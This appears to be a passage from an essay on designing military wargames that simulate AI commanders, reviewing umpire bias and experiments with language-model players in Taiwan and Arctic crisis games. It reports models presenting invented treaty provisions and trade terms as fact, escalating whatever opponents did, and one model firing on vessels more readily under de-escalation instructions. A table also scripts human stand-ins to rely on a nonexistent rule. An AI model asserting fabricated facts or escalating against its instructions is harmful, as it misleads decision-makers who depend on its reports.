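Even if the stand-in comes up with a superhuman plan in a staff wargame, a human umpire who thinks it is foolish may rule that it fails. No one had to approve the move that surprised the commentators in AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, because the rules of Go allowed it and the rest of the game showed whether it worked.

The chess grandmasters had this difficulty even after their lessons. Schut and colleagues found that the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. The researchers suspect the players returned to more familiar strategies. An umpire could make the same mistake by ruling against an unfamiliar strategy, and after two or three such rulings the stand-in will probably stop proposing anything unusual.

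An umpire who wants to reject a plan should therefore have to write down the enemy action that would defeat it, and the AI side should have a chance to answer. In one of the failed chess lessons, a grandmaster considered AlphaZero's move, a pawn advance, but rejected it because the opponent could reply with a rook move. AlphaZero had already analysed that reply and evaluated the rook as badly placed. The grandmaster might have dropped the objection after looking a few moves further.

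The umpire can also leave the enemy's reaction to the players on the other side, whose job is to predict it. Fixed rules or a computer model can settle physical questions, such as whether a convoy can cover 80 kilometres overnight. The umpire then has to judge only the remaining questions.

People can also be too generous to a machine's plans. Wilcox and Metcalf describe another game from July 2025 in which a team asked an AI tool for a plan at an early stage. The plan looked sound but ignored limited resources, and the players took half an hour to notice. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." An umpire who expects brilliance from the AI side could excuse its errors in the same way. A second umpire who doesn't know which side has the AI can check for both kinds of bias.

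### When the game assumes its conclusion

A victory that the rules helped to produce, like a tuned win rate, can't show that a real AI would have the same advantage, so it gives sceptics no reason to change their minds. It may well impress generals anyway, as the organisers of the game planned after the 2019 conference hoped.

Defense One's *Should I use AI in my wargame?*, by two RAND researchers, sorts games by whether their subject and their method are familiar. The danger is greatest when both are new, because there are no other results to check the game against. A game that uses newly invented handicaps to simulate a superhuman strategist is new in both respects.

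A better approach is to look for the smallest handicap that makes the unaided side's plan fail. Suppose a brigade can hold a river crossing when its reports are one turn old but loses it when they are two turns old. Its commander has learned how old the reports can be before the plan fails, and that finding doesn't depend on any view about AI. The sponsor can then use trials of real equipment to judge separately whether an enemy's AI could get two turns ahead.

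Someone who doubts the value of military AI could help choose the handicaps. Before play, the sponsor should write down which result would count against the project. If the sponsor would ask for the same money whatever the result, the game is a demonstration, and its organisers should present it as one.

### Games with real AI players

Human stand-ins also make human mistakes. They get tired, take offence and forget what they have read, but they rarely invent a treaty clause, as a language model might. Wargame experiments with real language models show some habits that a stand-in would not reproduce.

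In December 2023, George Mason University simulated a crisis in the Taiwan Strait with two separate groups of US security advisers, one played by people and the other entirely by GPT-4. Human players acting as China responded to each group separately. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) reports that the human advisers threatened force and tried to coerce China, while the AI advisers mostly reacted and tried to calm things down. China backed down against the human advisers but, against the AI advisers, attacked two groups of Taiwanese islands in preparation for an invasion.

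The AI also made more suggestions, including plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid. The human players hadn't thought of these but said afterwards that they would probably have considered them and often adopted them. However, the AI ignored some questions, and it kept its original priorities while the human players changed theirs as the crisis developed.

Jaffer and Jones acknowledge that they ran only one game, without a robust control. The China team consisted of Americans and wasn't completely separated from the human advisers' discussions, so it may have treated the two groups differently for reasons unrelated to their decisions.

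A much larger comparison suggested that language models could be more aggressive than people. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave a similar crisis to 214 national security experts in 48 teams, and had three models simulate teams in the same game. Each team could choose among 21 actions over two moves. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. (Here "about as often" means that the difference was not statistically significant.)

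The models also differed in how aggressive they were. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two to fire on Chinese vessels, and even more so when the president's instructions were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. So a stand-in has no single pattern of machine behavior to copy. GPT-4 looked cautious in one study and could be more aggressive than people in another, although both used scenarios from the same group at Stanford.

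When Lamparth and colleagues had a model write out a team's discussion, the players hardly argued, which the researchers call a "farcical harmony". Telling the model that the players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, didn't significantly change what the team did. A designer therefore couldn't have used these models to simulate a staff whose officers disagree.

In November 2025, George Mason had ChatGPT 4.0 play Russia against 15 officials from NATO countries, mostly defence attachés, in a crisis over a Russian drilling platform off Svalbard. Wolfe reports that the model combined military, diplomatic and economic moves coherently. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the United Nations, banned oil exports from the Arctic and released staged film of the boarding. This response split the NATO players, with some wanting to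 press on and others urging restraint. Some also said the speed of the AI's replies kept them under pressure.

Experts on Russia found the AI's version of the country too logical. It never made a nuclear threat, and its bureaucracy worked perfectly. This was partly because the AI's instructions penalised escalation and included little about how Russia's leaders behave. Players also noticed that the AI kept increasing the pressure whatever NATO did.

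The AI got facts wrong too. It cited a real treaty on safety at sea to justify a closed zone around the platform, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the treaty doesn't provide for such zones. It also offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland. A game master checking for obvious errors let both claims through.

A stand-in could copy many of these habits from a script.

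| Habit of the AI player | Where it appeared | Instruction for a human stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Covers every angle of a crisis | Taiwan game | Propose something for every ministry each turn |
| Leaves questions unanswered | Taiwan game | Ignore one question in five |
| Keeps its first priorities | Taiwan game | Rank your aims on turn 1 and never change the order |
| Has advisers who hardly argue | Lamparth and colleagues | Never report a disagreement |
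| Presents false claims as fact | Arctic game | Once a game, rely on a plausible rule that doesn't exist |
| Raises the pressure whatever happens | Arctic game | Write your escalation steps before play and follow them |

All of these games used models that are now old, and newer ones probably have different habits. The designer should run a current model through the scenario several times before writing the script, ideally changing the wording of its instructions between runs to see which habits persist.

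### What a model can replace

The Arctic and Taiwan games tested how well a model could stand in for people. In a game about an AI commander, the designer also wants to study the machine's own behaviour, so some of its apparent faults become useful evidence. Russia experts are right to complain about an opponent that never loses its temper, but a real AI commander might not lose its temper either. Defense One warns that replacing a person with an AI may teach players more about dealing with machines than about the problem in the scenario, but in this kind of game dealing with a machine is the problem in the scenario.

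A language model can already take over some of the stand-in's work. It can propose moves for a whole government within minutes and suggest options that a tired team would overlook. It can also play the same opening many times, which shows how much its choices vary. Someone still has to check its facts before the other side sees them, and record each correction so that the model doesn't look more reliable than it was.

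None of these experiments shows that a model can stand in for a superhuman strategist. Telling a model to plan "like a superintelligence" doesn't improve its judgement. The Arctic game's reviewers could judge whether the AI's moves resembled Russia's because they knew how Russia had behaved before. Nobody has similar experience of a superhuman commander, so a model that plays one may only be repeating what people have written about such machines.

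Officers who want to know what it is like to face a better planner can play Fog of War chess, a smaller game with hidden pieces and bluffing, in which an AI has beaten the best human player. They won't learn how an AI would defend a river crossing, but they can lose to plans that no person at the table devised, then review the game to find when it started to go wrong.
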